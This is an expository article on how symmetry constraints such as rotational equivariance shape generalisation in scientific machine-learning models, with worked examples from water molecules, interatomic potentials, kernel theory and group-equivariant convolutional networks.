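# How building symmetries into machine-learning models affects generalisation in the natural sciences

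## What it means for a model to respect a symmetry

Many quantities in the natural sciences have symmetries, meaning that certain changes to the system either leave the quantity the same or change it by a fixed rule. Moving or rotating a molecule leaves its energy unchanged, and rotating it rotates the forces on its atoms in the same way. Machine-learning models now predict such quantities in chemistry, materials science, biology, astronomy, fluid dynamics and particle physics, and researchers often know the relevant symmetries before they collect any data. They can put this knowledge into a model in several ways. How much it improves predictions on cases outside the training data depends on the field, the amount of data and whether the symmetry holds.

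A computer stores a molecule as a list of coordinates, which depend on where someone chose to put the axes. Lippmann and Hamprecht (2026), in *Rotational Equivariance in Machine Learning*, point out that a standard neural network treats a rotated molecule as an entirely different input, so it has to relearn the same physics in many orientations.

### One water molecule in two orientations

A single water molecule illustrates the idea. *TIP3P water model*, a page in the documentation for the atomic simulation program LAMMPS, gives the distance from each hydrogen to the oxygen as 0.9572 ångström (Å, a ten-billionth of a metre) and the angle between the two bonds as 104.52 degrees. In the flexible version of the model, each bond is a spring whose energy LAMMPS computes as E = K(r − r₀)², where r is the bond's current length, r₀ its resting length and K its stiffness, here 450 kcal/mol/Å².

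Stretching one bond by 0.1 Å and leaving the rest alone raises the energy from zero to 450 × 0.1² = 4.5 kcal/mol, and the spring pulls the two atoms together with a force of 2K(r − r₀) = 90 kcal/mol/Å. If the oxygen is at the origin and the molecule lies flat in the x–y plane, rotating it anticlockwise by 90 degrees sends every point (x, y) to (−y, x).

| Atom | Position before (Å) | Force before (kcal/mol/Å) | Position after | Force after |
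|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oxygen | (0, 0) | (71.2, 55.1) | (0, 0) | (−55.1, 71.2) |
| Stretched hydrogen | (0.836, 0.647) | (−71.2, −55.1) | (−0.647, 0.836) | (55.1, −71.2) |
| Other hydrogen | (−0.757, 0.586) | (0, 0) | (−0.586, −0.757) | (0, 0) |

All the hydrogen coordinates are different after the rotation. The stretched bond still has length √(0.647² + 0.836²) = 1.057 Å, so the energy is still 4.5 kcal/mol. Each force in the last column is the earlier force after the same substitution, (x, y) to (−y, x). The energy is *invariant* under the rotation, meaning that it doesn't change, and the forces are *equivariant*, meaning that they rotate with the input.

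Rotations form a *group*, a set of transformations in which doing one member after another always amounts to a single member, one member does nothing, and every member has an inverse that undoes it. Combining them must also be associative, meaning that in a run of three transformations it makes no difference which neighbouring pair one combines first. The quarter turns of the plane form a group with four members, and turning by 90 degrees and then by 270 returns to the start. The *orbit* of an input is the set of all versions of it that the group produces. The stretched water molecule has an orbit of four poses under quarter turns and of infinitely many under all rotations in space, and its energy is 4.5 kcal/mol in every pose.

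For a function f, an input x and any member g of the group, equivariance is the equation

f(gx) = g f(x).

Rotating a molecule and then computing the forces gives the same result as computing the forces and then rotating them. The group may act differently on the input and the output. Domina, Abbott and colleagues (2026), in *How unconstrained machine-learning models learn physical symmetries*, write ρ(g) for its action on the output, which gives the equation f(gx) = ρ(g)f(x). When ρ(g) leaves the output unchanged, as with the energy, this becomes the equation for invariance, f(gx) = f(x).

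If the input to an equivariant function has a symmetry, the output must have it too. For example, a water molecule with both bonds at their rest length looks the same after a half turn about the line that runs through the oxygen and midway between the hydrogens. Its dipole moment, the vector from the negative to the positive charge, must also be unchanged by that half turn, so it must lie along the line. An equivariant model cannot predict any other direction, whatever data it is trained on.

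Ordinary networks do not satisfy the equation, as an example from Lippmann and Hamprecht shows. ReLU, a common network operation, replaces negative numbers with zero. Applying ReLU to the vector (1, 1) and then a half turn gives (−1, −1), but applying the half turn first and then ReLU gives (0, 0). A network full of such operations can still come close to equivariance after training. Domina and colleagues measure how close with the *equivariance error*, which is the standard deviation of the model's outputs over the whole orbit of an input, after each output is transformed back. A model that gave 4.4, 4.5, 4.6 and 4.5 kcal/mol for the four quarter turns of the water molecule would have an equivariance error of 0.07 kcal/mol. A *constrained model*, whose architecture obeys the symmetry whatever its weights, has an error of zero apart from rounding. An *unconstrained model* can break the symmetry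 and has to learn it.

### Symmetries across the sciences

Rotation is only one of the transformations that matter in practice.

| Transformation | Example | Effect on the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Translation | A galaxy at a different place in a telescope image | Its type stays the same |
| Rotation | The water molecule above | Energy stays, forces turn |
| Reflection | A molecule and its mirror image | Energy stays, forces reflect |
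| Permutation of identical particles | Swapping the labels of water's two hydrogens | Energy stays, the list of forces changes order |
| Reverse complement | The DNA sequence GATTC, which reads GAATC on the opposite strand | A protein that binds this stretch of the double helix still binds it |
| Lorentz boost (a change to a viewpoint moving at constant velocity) | The spray of particles from a collision | Energies and momenta change by a fixed rule, their combined mass stays |
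| Gauge transformation | The field that binds quarks, with its three "colour" axes chosen anew at every point of space and time | Every measurable quantity stays the same |

Some of these symmetries need more care than the table suggests. Vectors can behave in two ways under reflection. Reversing every position and momentum in a system reverses the forces but not the angular momentum, which is a cross product of position and momentum. A model that handles reflections correctly has to distinguish the two kinds of vector. There is no largest boost, so, as Domina and colleagues note, one cannot average evenly over all boosts as one can over rotations. Gauge transformations act separately at each point, whereas a rotation turns the whole molecule at once.

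### Interatomic potentials

Much of the experimental evidence on symmetry comes from models called *interatomic potentials*, which take the positions and chemical elements of a set of atoms and return their energy and the forces on them. Chemists and materials scientists simulate how atoms move by computing the forces, moving each atom a tiny step, and repeating. Quantum mechanics gives accurate forces, usually through density functional theory, an approximate way of solving for the electrons. The computation required grows steeply with the number of atoms, and *E(3)-Equivariant Graph Neural Networks for Data-Efficient and Accurate Interatomic Potentials* (Batzner, Musaelian and colleagues, 2021) explains that this keeps such simulations small and short even on the largest supercomputers. Spring-like formulas of the kind used above for water are orders of magnitude faster, but their simple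 form limits their accuracy.

A machine-learning potential is a flexible model fitted to the results of quantum calculations on a sample of structures. Lysogorskiy, Bochkarev and Drautz (2026) write in *Efficient Machine Learning Interatomic Potentials* that these models come close to the accuracy of the quantum calculation with several orders of magnitude less computation. They also stress that, unusually, the law behind the data is completely known, and the model is a faster approximation to it. This makes potentials a good test bed for symmetry, because the symmetries are known in advance. The energy of an isolated set of atoms does not change under translation, rotation, inversion through a point, or exchange of two atoms of the same element.

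Most potentials compute the total energy as a sum of one contribution per atom, each depending on the neighbours within a cutoff distance, so the computation grows in proportion to the number of atoms. The forces are the negative gradient of the energy, F = −∇E, so they are equivariant if the energy is invariant. If E(Rx) = E(x) for every rotation R, differentiating both sides with respect to x gives Rᵀ∇E(Rx) = ∇E(x), and multiplying by −R gives F(Rx) = R F(x). Some potentials predict forces directly, which is faster, but this derivation does not apply to them, and nothing guarantees that a simulation using them conserves energy.

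Some older formulas do not respect every symmetry on the list. CHARMM and AMBER, two sets of formulas for biological molecules, give each atom a fixed type according to its bonds, so exchanging two hydrogens of different types can change the energy. Lysogorskiy and colleagues attribute this choice to convenience, at a time when no formula was flexible enough to distinguish bonding environments.

### Three meanings of "generalises better"

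The claim that symmetry helps a model generalise can mean that it lowers the error on new samples from the same source as the training data, which is what most benchmarks measure. For example, Batzner and colleagues trained their equivariant network NequIP on 1,000 snapshots from a quantum simulation of a lithium conductor. Its average force error on other snapshots of the same material was 8.3 meV/Å (a meV is a thousandth of an electronvolt).

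Respecting a symmetry can also mean giving correct answers on poses absent from the training data. For example, a model fitted only to upright water molecules would have to give the right energy for one lying on its side. Ordinary test sets may not include such poses.

In its most ambitious sense, generalisation means giving correct answers in a new physical regime, such as another temperature, another phase or a molecule of another size. Batzner and colleagues tested this by training NequIP on 1,000 structures of molten lithium phosphate at 3,000 kelvin and applying it to the solid glass at 600 kelvin. The average force error was 24.8 meV/Å on the glass, compared with 38.6 meV/Å on melt structures not used in training, and simulations with the model reproduced the spacing and angles of the atoms in the glass almost perfectly. The error was probably lower on the glass partly because atoms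 move less at lower temperatures and so feel smaller forces. The test involved only NequIP, so it doesn't show how much equivariance contributed.

A symmetry constraint guarantees correct predictions on new poses of a molecule only if the model is correct on one pose. If a constrained model predicts 3.0 kcal/mol for the stretched water molecule, where the true value is 4.5, it will predict 3.0 in every orientation. The constraint also doesn't determine how the energies of molecules on different orbits relate. For example, if the training data contain bonds stretched by 0.1 Å and the test molecule has one stretched by 0.3 Å, no rotation turns one molecule into the other, so the model must get the relation between their energies from data or other assumptions. Constrained models often have lower error on new samples in practice, and this can be proved under certain conditions, but it doesn't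 follow from the definition. Even a correct prediction for one pose may be wrong for another if the real system lacks the symmetry, as when an external electric field gives space a preferred direction.

A model that learns a symmetry from examples is not guaranteed to handle even new poses correctly. Lippmann and Hamprecht warn that learned equivariance may fail on inputs unlike those in training, whereas a built-in symmetry stays exact on such inputs.

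### Reading a learning curve

A *learning curve* shows how test error falls as the training set grows. The usual procedure is to train the same model on larger and larger subsets of the data and measure each version on the same test set. The results often follow a power law,

error = A / Nᵇ,

where N is the number of training examples. On a plot with logarithmic axes this is a straight line. A sets its height, and b, the *scaling exponent*, sets its steepness. The same form can describe error against the number of parameters or the amount of computation.

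Any two points give b as the logarithm of the ratio of errors divided by the logarithm of the ratio of training sizes. NequIP's force error on the lithium conductor was 109.9 meV/Å with 10 training structures, 28.4 with 100, 8.3 with 1,000 and 4.9 with 2,500. The first pair gives b = log(109.9/28.4) / log(100/10) = 0.59, and the later pairs give 0.53 and 0.58, so the points lie close to one line on logarithmic axes. If the line continued, halving the last error would require training on about 8,600 structures.

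Small differences in b have large effects. Ngo and Ravanbakhsh (2025), in *Scaling Laws and Symmetry, Evidence from Neural Force Fields*, fitted exponents for four networks on a set of 34 million molecular structures. The two right-hand columns are calculated from those exponents.

| Network | b | Error left after ten times the data | Data needed to halve the error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unconstrained | 0.31 | 49% | 9.4 times as much |
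| Constrained, with vector features | 0.39 | 41% | 5.9 times |
| Constrained, using distances and angles among up to four atoms | 0.50 | 32% | 4 times |
| Constrained, with finer angular features | 0.75 | 18% | 2.5 times |

These exponents apply when the amount of data is the limiting factor. A model with too few parameters hits a separate limit, which the same study fits with its own term.

A model whose error falls faster with more data can still have the higher error when data is scarce. Suppose one model has error 100/N^0.3 after training on N examples, and another has error 400/N^0.5. With 100 examples the first has the lower error, 25 against 40. The two are equal at 1,024 examples, and by 10,000 the second has the lower error, 4.0 against 6.3. A comparison at a single training size therefore doesn't show which model would do better with more data. Researchers long assumed that, for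 a given task, the choice of architecture changes A but not b in the error formula A/N^b. Whether symmetry can change b is one of the main disputes in the field.

According to Lysogorskiy and colleagues, random noise in the data averages out at a rate of b = 0.5, and an exponent well below that suggests that the model, the data or the training procedure could be improved. A curve that flattens points to a limit in the model itself or to noise in the reference calculations.

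*Machine-learning interatomic potentials from a users perspective* (2025) compared potentials while adding training data in ten equal steps, and the learning curves for an aluminium–copper–zirconium alloy hardly followed a power law. Error fell slightly for two equivariant networks, Allegro and MACE, and stayed nearly constant for NequIP. For the other potentials, statistical noise affected the error more than the amount of data did, and one type got slightly worse as data were added. An exponent fitted to a few single runs on data like these would mean little.

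### Four routes

There are four main ways to give a model a symmetry. A designer can build it in by using only network operations that each satisfy f(gx) = g f(x). *Data augmentation* trains the model on randomly transformed copies of the examples, with labels transformed to match, so that it learns the symmetry. *Group averaging* runs a model on several transformed copies of an input, transforms the outputs back and takes their mean. *Canonicalisation* moves each input to a standard pose, runs the model, then moves the output back.

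Augmentation works with any network and any of these groups, but it leaves some equivariance error. The other methods can make the symmetry exact, but averaging over a finite sample of rotations only approximates the average over all of them, and using a standard pose requires that pose to be well defined, which it may not be for a nearly spherical object.

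## Why a known symmetry lowers the amount of data needed

A model constrained by a symmetry gives consistent answers across an orbit, but those answers can all be wrong, so consistency doesn't guarantee lower error on new samples. Earlier theory supplied only upper bounds. Enforcing a symmetry shrinks the set of functions a model can represent, which reduces the worst-case difference between training and test error. Elesedy and Zaidi (2021), in *Provably Strict Generalisation Benefit for Equivariant Models*, objected that such bounds don't show whether symmetry helps on any ordinary problem, since standard training might find nearly symmetric solutions by itself. They proved that the benefit is strictly positive and calculated it for linear models.

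### The part of a model that averages to zero

Take any predictor f, symmetric or not, and average it over the group:

s(x) = average over all g of g⁻¹f(gx).

For an invariant quantity such as energy, g⁻¹ leaves the output unchanged, so s(x) is the mean prediction over the orbit of x. The function s is always equivariant. The remainder, a = f − s, averages to zero over every orbit, and Elesedy and Zaidi call it the anti-symmetric part of f. For rotations of the plane, the function r² + r³ cos θ splits into r², which depends only on the distance from the origin, and r³ cos θ, which averages to zero around each circle centred on the origin.

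Their result needs two conditions. The true relation f* must be equivariant, and the inputs must have a symmetric distribution, so that x and gx are equally likely for every g. The labels y may contain noise if it has mean zero and is independent of the input. Replacing f with s then lowers the expected squared error by exactly the squared norm of a:

mean of |y − f(x)|² − mean of |y − s(x)|² = mean of |a(x)|².

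The proof is short. The noise adds the same amount to both errors on the left, so it cancels. Write e = f* − s for the error of the symmetric part. The error of f is then e − a, and

|e − a|² = |e|² − 2e·a + |a|².

We still need to show that e·a has mean zero. Suppose the output is invariant. Because x and gx are equally likely, e(x)a(x) and e(gx)a(gx) have the same mean. Because f* and s are both invariant, e(gx) = e(x), so the mean of e(x)a(x) equals the mean of e(x)a(gx) for every g. Averaging over the group replaces a(gx) with its orbit average, which is zero. For vector outputs such as forces, the same steps work after rotating the vectors back, because rotation preserves dot products.

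The stretched water molecule illustrates this identity. If a model predicts 3.9, 4.0, 4.1 and 4.0 kcal/mol for the four quarter turns and the true energy is 4.5, its mean squared error is 0.255. The averaged model predicts 4.0 in every pose and has a mean squared error of 0.25. The difference, 0.005, is the mean square of the deviations from 4.0 (−0.1, 0, 0.1 and 0), which is the square of the model's equivariance error of about 0.07. Averaging therefore reduces the mean squared error by exactly the squared equivariance error, averaged over inputs, so a model that has already learned the symmetry well gains little. The remaining 0.25 comes from the 0.5 kcal/mol gap between the average prediction and the true energy, which averaging doesn't change.

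A constrained model trained from the start may do better than s, so the identity gives a lower bound on how much the best symmetric model can gain over f.

### A worked case: linear regression

The identity doesn't predict how large a will be after training on n examples. Elesedy and Zaidi calculated this for linear regression with d independent, normally distributed inputs. The label is a weighted sum of the inputs plus noise, and least squares estimates the weights. If the true weights respect the symmetry and n is greater than d + 1, the expected gap in test error between the fitted model and its averaged version is

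gap = noise variance × dim A / (n − d − 1).

Here dim A is the number of independent directions in weight space that the symmetry rules out. Take d = 10, n = 31 and noise variance 1, so that the denominator is 20. If reordering the ten inputs never changes the label, the label can depend only on their sum, so nine of the ten directions are ruled out and the gap is 9/20 = 0.45. If the only symmetry is that reversing the sign of the first input doesn't change the label, the first weight must be zero, so dim A is 1 and the gap is 1/20 = 0.05.

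In this example, ordinary least squares has an error of 10/20 = 0.5, on top of the unavoidable noise in the labels. That error is spread evenly over the ten directions, 0.05 in each, and averaging removes the part in directions the symmetry forbids. Permutation symmetry leaves one direction and cuts the error to 0.05, while the reflection leaves nine and cuts it only to 0.45.

The table extends the example to other sample sizes. The last column applies the same formula to a regression on only the sum of the inputs, which builds the symmetry into the fit.

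| Training examples | Ordinary least squares | Averaged over the reflection | Averaged over all permutations | Permutation symmetry built in before fitting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 10 | 9 | 1 | 0.10 |
| 31 | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.05 | 0.034 |
| 111 | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.01 | 0.009 |

With 12 examples, building the symmetry into the model gives one-tenth the error of averaging over the symmetry after training. The two methods give nearly the same results when data are plentiful.

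The errors grow so large near n = d because least squares divides the noise in each direction by the amount that the training inputs vary along it. When n is barely above d, the inputs hardly vary along some direction, so the fit divides by a number close to zero. The expected gap is infinite for n between d − 1 and d + 1. Elesedy and Zaidi connect this to "double descent", in which test error peaks where a model has just enough parameters to fit its training data exactly.

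Below that range, many sets of weights fit the data perfectly, and the result applies to the set with the smallest norm. Because the data no longer determine the weights, the gap has a second term that is present even when there is no noise. With d = 10, n = 5, unit-variance inputs and true weights of length 1, the gap under permutation symmetry is 1.33, of which 0.21 would remain if the labels were exact.

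The formula also covers equivariant outputs. A linear map from ten inputs to ten outputs has 100 weights, but if permuting the inputs must permute the outputs in the same way, the symmetry leaves only two free parameters. One multiplies each input's own value, and the other multiplies the sum of all the inputs.

### When the gain equals the size of the group

In the linear example, permutation symmetry reduced the error only tenfold, even though ten objects have 3,628,800 permutations, because an unconstrained linear model has only ten weights. More flexible models can gain more. Theorists have studied them mostly through *kernel ridge regression*, which is fitted with a penalty that favours smooth functions and predicts with a weighted sum of similarities between the new input and each training input. The similarity function is the kernel, and averaging it over the group makes every prediction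 invariant. Theorists study kernel methods partly because very wide neural networks behave like them in certain training regimes.

Elesedy (2021), in *Provably Strict Generalisation Benefit for Invariance in Kernel Methods*, extended the strict benefit to this setting. The gap between a kernel model and its averaged version is at least

(noise variance × D + B) / (√n M + ρ/√n)²,

where M is the largest value of the kernel, ρ the strength of the penalty, B a non-negative term for the mismatch between model and target, and D an effective dimension of the non-invariant functions that the kernel can represent. D is positive whenever the kernel can represent any such function. For large n the bound shrinks in proportion to 1/n, as in linear regression. Elesedy concludes that a kernel model cannot learn the invariance from examples until their number dominates D. This is a lower bound with a probably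 loose constant, so it doesn't give the number of examples that symmetry saves.

In *On the Sample Complexity of Learning under Invariance and Geometric Stability*, Bietti, Venturi and Bruna (2021) estimated that saving for groups of permutations, with inputs spread evenly over a sphere. Any reasonable function on the sphere can be built from polynomials of increasing degree, and the saving depends on the fraction of these that are invariant. At high degree the fraction approaches one over the size of the group, but at low degree it can be much larger. For permutations of ten inputs, one in ten of the degree-one polynomials is invariant, which gives the tenfold reduction in the linear example.

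With few examples, a kernel model can learn only the low-degree parts of the target function, and it learns higher-degree parts as data accumulate. The saving from symmetry therefore grows with the number of examples. For a finite group and a fixed number of input variables, an invariant kernel with enough data learns as if its number of examples were multiplied by nearly the size of the group.

Multiplying the effective amount of data by the size of the symmetry group may help only modestly in high dimensions. If the target is known only to have bounded slope, the error on a sphere in d dimensions falls as n to the power −2/(d + 1), where n is the number of examples. For d = 10, halving the error takes about 45 times as many examples, while a group of four members multiplies the effective data by at most four and so lowers the error by at most 22%. Bietti and colleagues show that no method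 can do better in general under these assumptions, so symmetry alone doesn't remove the difficulty of learning functions of many variables.

### When the sample is small compared with the dimension

Images and spectra have thousands of inputs, so real datasets may be far from the limit of unlimited data at fixed dimension. *Learning with invariances in random features and kernel models* (Mei, Misiakiewicz and Montanari, 2021) lets the dimension and the sample size grow together. Its main example is a row of d pixels whose label stays the same when the row shifts cyclically, so that pixels leaving one end reappear at the other. To learn a polynomial of degree k, an ordinary kernel needs many more than dᵏ examples, while an invariant kernel needs many more than dᵏ⁻¹. With 30 pixels and a cubic target, these thresholds are on the order of 27,000 and 900 examples.

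The saving is a factor of d, which equals the number of shifts here but not in general. The paper also treats continuous shifts of a signal made up of d frequency components. That group has infinitely many members, so counting the transformed copies of each example would predict an infinite saving, but the saving is still a factor of d.

Mei and colleagues checked the thresholds with simulations at d = 30, and the error fell at about the predicted sample sizes for linear, quadratic and cubic targets. They also randomly shifted MNIST images of handwritten digits so that the symmetry held exactly. The invariant kernel needed far fewer images for the same error. The reduction in data grew as they kept more frequency components of the images, then levelled off because real images vary little in most directions, which makes their effective dimension smaller than their pixel count.

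In this regime, averaging a trained kernel model strictly improves it, but only slightly. An ordinary kernel model with between dᵏ and dᵏ⁺¹ examples recovers the part of the target up to degree k almost perfectly and predicts almost nothing of the rest. The recovered part is already symmetric, so the model's anti-symmetric part, which averaging removes, is tiny. The remaining error consists of missing higher-degree terms, which averaging cannot supply. An invariant kernel can learn a further degree from the same examples. When the group is finite, training an ordinary kernel on every transformed copy of the data gives exactly the same predictor as the invariant kernel, but takes more computation.

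### When a symmetry lowers the dimension

Rotations form a continuous group, for which "the size of the group" is not a useful number. Tahmasebi and Jegelka (2023), in *The Exact Sample Complexity Gain from Invariances for Kernel Regression*, found a different kind of gain. They treat each orbit as a single point, since an invariant function has only one value on it, and measure the space formed by these points. For a target with s derivatives, the squared error of an invariant kernel model is proportional to

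(noise variance × V / n)^(s / (s + d/2)),

where V is the volume of the space of orbits and d is its dimension.

A finite group divides V by the number of its members and leaves d unchanged. Dividing V by 12 has the same effect as multiplying n by 12, so each example is worth as many examples as the group has members. A continuous group lowers d by up to the number of parameters needed to specify one of its transformations, which changes the exponent.

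The water molecule gives a rough illustration. With its centre of mass fixed, six numbers describe the positions of its three atoms. Rotations have three parameters, and removing them leaves three numbers, such as the two bond lengths and the angle between the bonds. If the energy has six derivatives, the exponent in the error rate rises from 6/9 = 0.67 to 6/7.5 = 0.80. Ten times the data would then leave 16% of the squared error instead of 22%. The two hydrogens are also interchangeable, and this finite symmetry halves the volume V, which has the same effect as doubling the sample.

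If error falls with the number of training examples N as A / Nᵇ, a finite symmetry group lowers A, and a continuous group can also raise b by reducing the effective dimension of the data. The dimension doesn't always fall by the group's full number of parameters, because some rotations may leave a point unchanged. Tahmasebi and Jegelka's formula corrects for this. They also proved that no estimator can improve on this rate by more than a constant factor for all functions of the given smoothness.

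### From kernels to trained networks

These theorems assume an exact symmetry, and the results on strict benefit also require all poses to be equally likely. Otherwise, averaging over poses can mix in bad predictions for poses that never occur. Tahmasebi and Jegelka assume uniform sampling for simplicity and state that their rates hold without this assumption.

The theory has further gaps for deep networks. A network learns its features by gradient descent, whereas a kernel is fixed before training. The theorems compare one method with and without the symmetry, but real constrained and unconstrained networks usually also differ in their layers, size and how easily they train. Elesedy and Zaidi left open whether the best network for a symmetric target must be symmetric in every layer. If it need not be, a network with unconstrained layers could sometimes approximate the target better than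 a constrained one of the same size.

Real datasets also rarely contain two examples from the same orbit. Zhu, An and Huang (2021), in *Understanding the Generalization Benefit of Model Invariance from a Data Perspective*, point out that no two photographs in CIFAR-10, a standard image collection, are rotated versions of each other. They measure a transformation by the size of the smallest subset of the data from which it can approximately reproduce the rest. A small subset tightens the bound on the gap between training and test error, if the model also responds smoothly to changes in its input. The transformations don't have to form a group, so the argument also covers cropping, which can't be undone. In tests on four image datasets, transformations with smaller subsets were associated with smaller gaps. But requiring invariance can raise the training error, so a smaller gap doesn't guarantee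 a lower test error.

### Measuring how much data a symmetry replaces

In *Measuring the Symmetry-Data Exchange Rate*, Adly (2026) tested the predicted saving on small trained networks. The inputs were points in a ring, labelled by whether cos(nθ) is positive, where θ is the point's angle. The labels form a pattern of n petals that looks the same after a turn of 360/n degrees. Adly used seven values of n from 1 to 12, flipped 5% of the labels, and gave every network the same 1,185 parameters. Adly then recorded the smallest training set, from 50 to 6,400 points, with which at least three of five runs reached 80% accuracy.

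More petals make the task harder for every network, so Adly compared each symmetric network with an ordinary one on the same task. The rate in the table is the slope of the saving in data against n on logarithmic axes. Theory predicts a rate of 1, so doubling the group's size should double the saving.

| Network | Rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Averages its output over the n correct rotations | 1.28 | 0.92 to 2.05 |
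| Averages over n rotations at 0.7 times the correct angle | −0.77 | −1.93 to 1.48 |
| Ordinary network with a penalty on large weights | −0.04 | −0.66 to 1.09 |
| Ordinary network, with rotated copies in training only | none | missed the target for n of 3 or more |

At n = 12 the symmetric network needed 400 examples and the ordinary one needed 6,400, a 16-fold saving compared with the 12-fold saving theory predicts. This result is fragile, though. In a rerun with new random seeds, the symmetric network needed 1,600 examples instead of 400. The interval in the table ignores variation between training runs, and an interval that includes this variation runs from −0.63 to 1.72. A repeat with more closely spaced training sizes gave a rate of −0.82, with an interval that includes both positive and negative values. Adly also chose the relative rate after seeing the first results.

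The wrong-angle network gives firmer evidence because it does the same amount of averaging as the correct network. If averaging helped only by restricting the model, it should have helped here too. The wrong-angle network's rate was 1.97 lower than the correct network's (interval 0.79 to 3.26). The data don't establish that it was worse than having no constraint, since its own interval includes zero. When the network trained on rotated copies also averaged its predictions over rotations at test time, it matched the symmetric network exactly, because in this design the two are then the same computation. This would not hold for networks that keep symmetric features in their inner layers.

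### Training on a quarter of the orientations

Adly's training points covered every angle. Wang (2026), in *Exact equivariance, kept through training, buys zero-shot generalisation across the symmetry group*, instead trained networks on a 90-degree wedge of orientations and tested them on the remaining orientations. The networks encode the state of a physical system and predict the encoding one step later. One task simulates a block being pushed across a table, and others use three-dimensional point clouds.

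An equivariant network must have the same error on unseen orientations as on seen ones, whatever its weights, so the measured ratio of 1.00 only confirms that the code was correct. For the unconstrained networks, which had 4.5 to 7.4 times as many parameters, the median ratio of error on the worst unseen orientation to error inside the wedge of seen orientations was 12.7 for the simulated block, 17.2 for the point clouds, and 24.8 for point clouds that were also shifted in space.

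In the block task, the unconstrained network failed at new orientations mainly in predicting the direction of the block. Its error for that output rose from 0.77 to 2.33, where 1 is the error from predicting no change at all. It still predicted the position of the pusher fairly well, since that position changes almost linearly with the action.

Inside the wedge, Wang found no advantage for the equivariant networks, and larger unconstrained networks sometimes fitted better. Recordings of a real robot arm gave the same pattern. On the arm's usual orientations, the equivariant model's error was 0.003 and the unconstrained model's was 0.004. Under random rotations, the equivariant model's error stayed the same, while the unconstrained model's rose 11.4-fold.

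A likely reason is that the theorems measure error over the whole orbit, whereas a test inside the wedge doesn't include the other orientations. On a synthetic task where the test covered every orientation, the equivariant network trained on 32 examples matched the best error that the unconstrained one reached with 512. The unconstrained networks in the main comparison were trained without rotated copies, and when Wang added copies covering the whole group, the ratio fell to between 1.06 and 1.46. Symmetry also gave the equivariant network the same mediocre accuracy at every orientation. With 512 training examples, its error on the point clouds was about 0.43 times the error from predicting no change, at both new and familiar orientations.

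## Sharing weights across shifts and rotations of images and sequences

In the linear examples above, a symmetry lowered error by ruling out some weights. Networks for images and sequences do the same by reusing one set of weights at many positions and, in some designs, at many orientations. The most familiar example is the convolutional network, whose layers are equivariant under shifts.

### One filter at every position

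A convolution slides a short list of weights, the filter, along the input and computes a weighted sum at each position. The filter (−1, 1), for example, subtracts each value from the next one.

| | Signal | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0 0 2 5 1 0 0 0 | 0 2 3 −4 −1 0 0 |
| Shifted one place right | 0 0 0 2 5 1 0 0 | 0 0 2 3 −4 −1 0 |

Shifting the signal by any number of places shifts the output by the same number. If the signal is f and the filter is ψ, the output at position x is the sum over y of f(y)ψ(y − x). Shifting the signal by t replaces f(y) with f(y − t). Renaming y − t as y turns each term into f(y)ψ(y − (x − t)), so the sum is the old output at position x − t.

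A fully connected layer, which has a separate weight for every pair of input and output, would need 8 × 7 = 56 weights here, while the filter has two. For an image of 150 × 150 pixels and an output of the same size, the fully connected layer needs 506 million weights, while a 3 × 3 filter has nine. Only part of this reduction comes from symmetry. Shift symmetry requires the same weights at every position, but it allows a filter as long as the signal. Choosing a short filter adds the assumption that neighbouring values matter most.

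### Four rotations of one filter

An ordinary convolution is not equivariant under rotation. Consider a 3 × 3 filter with −1 in its left column, 0 in the middle and +1 on the right. It gives 3 on a patch whose right column is 1 and whose other pixels are 0. Rotating the patch by 90 degrees, so that the 1s are in its top row, changes the output to 0. An ordinary network can detect both patterns only by learning a second filter.

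In *Group Equivariant Convolutional Networks*, Cohen and Welling (2016) proposed applying each filter in several orientations, such as the four related by quarter turns.

1. Copy the filter four times, turned anticlockwise by 0, 90, 180 and 270 degrees. The four copies respond to patches that are bright on the right, top, left and bottom.
2. Slide each copy over the image, which gives four output maps.
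3. Apply ReLU or a similar function to every number in the maps.

Before the third step, the patch with the bright right column gives (3, 0, −3, 0) in the four maps. The turned patch gives (0, 3, 0, −3), the same numbers moved one place along the list. Turning a whole image therefore turns each map and moves its content to the next map. ReLU preserves equivariance here because a quarter turn only moves the numbers around and ReLU applies the same function to each one, whereas it broke equivariance when applied to the coordinates of a vector.

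When the second layer rotates a filter by a quarter turn, it must move the filter's weights to new positions and also to the next map in the list. Suppose a filter detects the top right corner of a dark square. The edge below the corner is bright on the right, and the edge to the left of the corner is bright on top. The filter therefore has weights in the "right" map just below its centre and in the "top" map just to the left. After a quarter turn, the corner is at the top left of the square. The edge to its right is bright on top, and the edge below it is bright on the left. If the weights only changed positions, the turned filter would respond to a pair of edges that don't form a corner.

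The proof is the same as for shifts. Let g be any combination of a shift and a quarter turn, and define the output at g as the sum over y of f(y)ψ(g⁻¹y). Transforming the image by any such combination u replaces f(y) with f(u⁻¹y), and changing the summation variable gives the old output at u⁻¹g. In later layers the sum runs over both positions and orientations, and the same argument holds.

To get an answer that doesn't depend on orientation, the network takes the maximum or average of the four maps at each position, and then the maximum or average over all positions.

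Cohen and Welling tested group convolutions on 10,000 randomly rotated training images of handwritten digits. An ordinary layer in their network had 20 input maps and 20 filters of 3 × 3 pixels, or 20 × 20 × 9 = 3,600 weights. A group layer had 10 filters, each with weights for 10 features in four orientations. It also had 3,600 weights, but it produced 40 maps and needed about four times as much computation. The group network cut test error from 5.03% to 2.28%. A third network, which took the maximum over rotations after every layer, had an error of 3.21%. Pooling that early discards the direction of each edge, so later layers can't detect whether two edges have the right relative orientation to form a corner.

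On the CIFAR-10 photographs, sharing filters across quarter turns and reflections reduced the error of a 44-layer network from 9.45% to 6.46% without augmentation. When both networks trained on flipped and slightly shifted copies, the error was 5.61% without the sharing and 4.94% with it, so simple augmentation removed most of the gap. The sharing helped even though the data did not have the full symmetry, since objects in these photographs are usually upright.

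### Filters for any angle

A model cannot store a separate copy of a filter for every angle when the angles are continuous. A *steerable filter* avoids this problem because every rotated copy of it is a weighted sum of a few fixed filters. Suppose two filters have weights x·w(r) and y·w(r), where (x, y) is the position relative to the centre and w depends only on the distance r. The first filter rotated by an angle θ equals cos θ times the first plus sin θ times the second. The outputs of these two filters therefore determine the response at every angle.

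When the image turns, this pair of outputs turns like a vector. For example, (3, 0) becomes (2.6, 1.5) after a turn of 30 degrees, and its length remains 3. Applying ReLU to each component would break this behaviour, so the network must use functions whose output turns with the vector, such as rescaling it according to its length. The same idea in three dimensions underlies many interatomic potentials.

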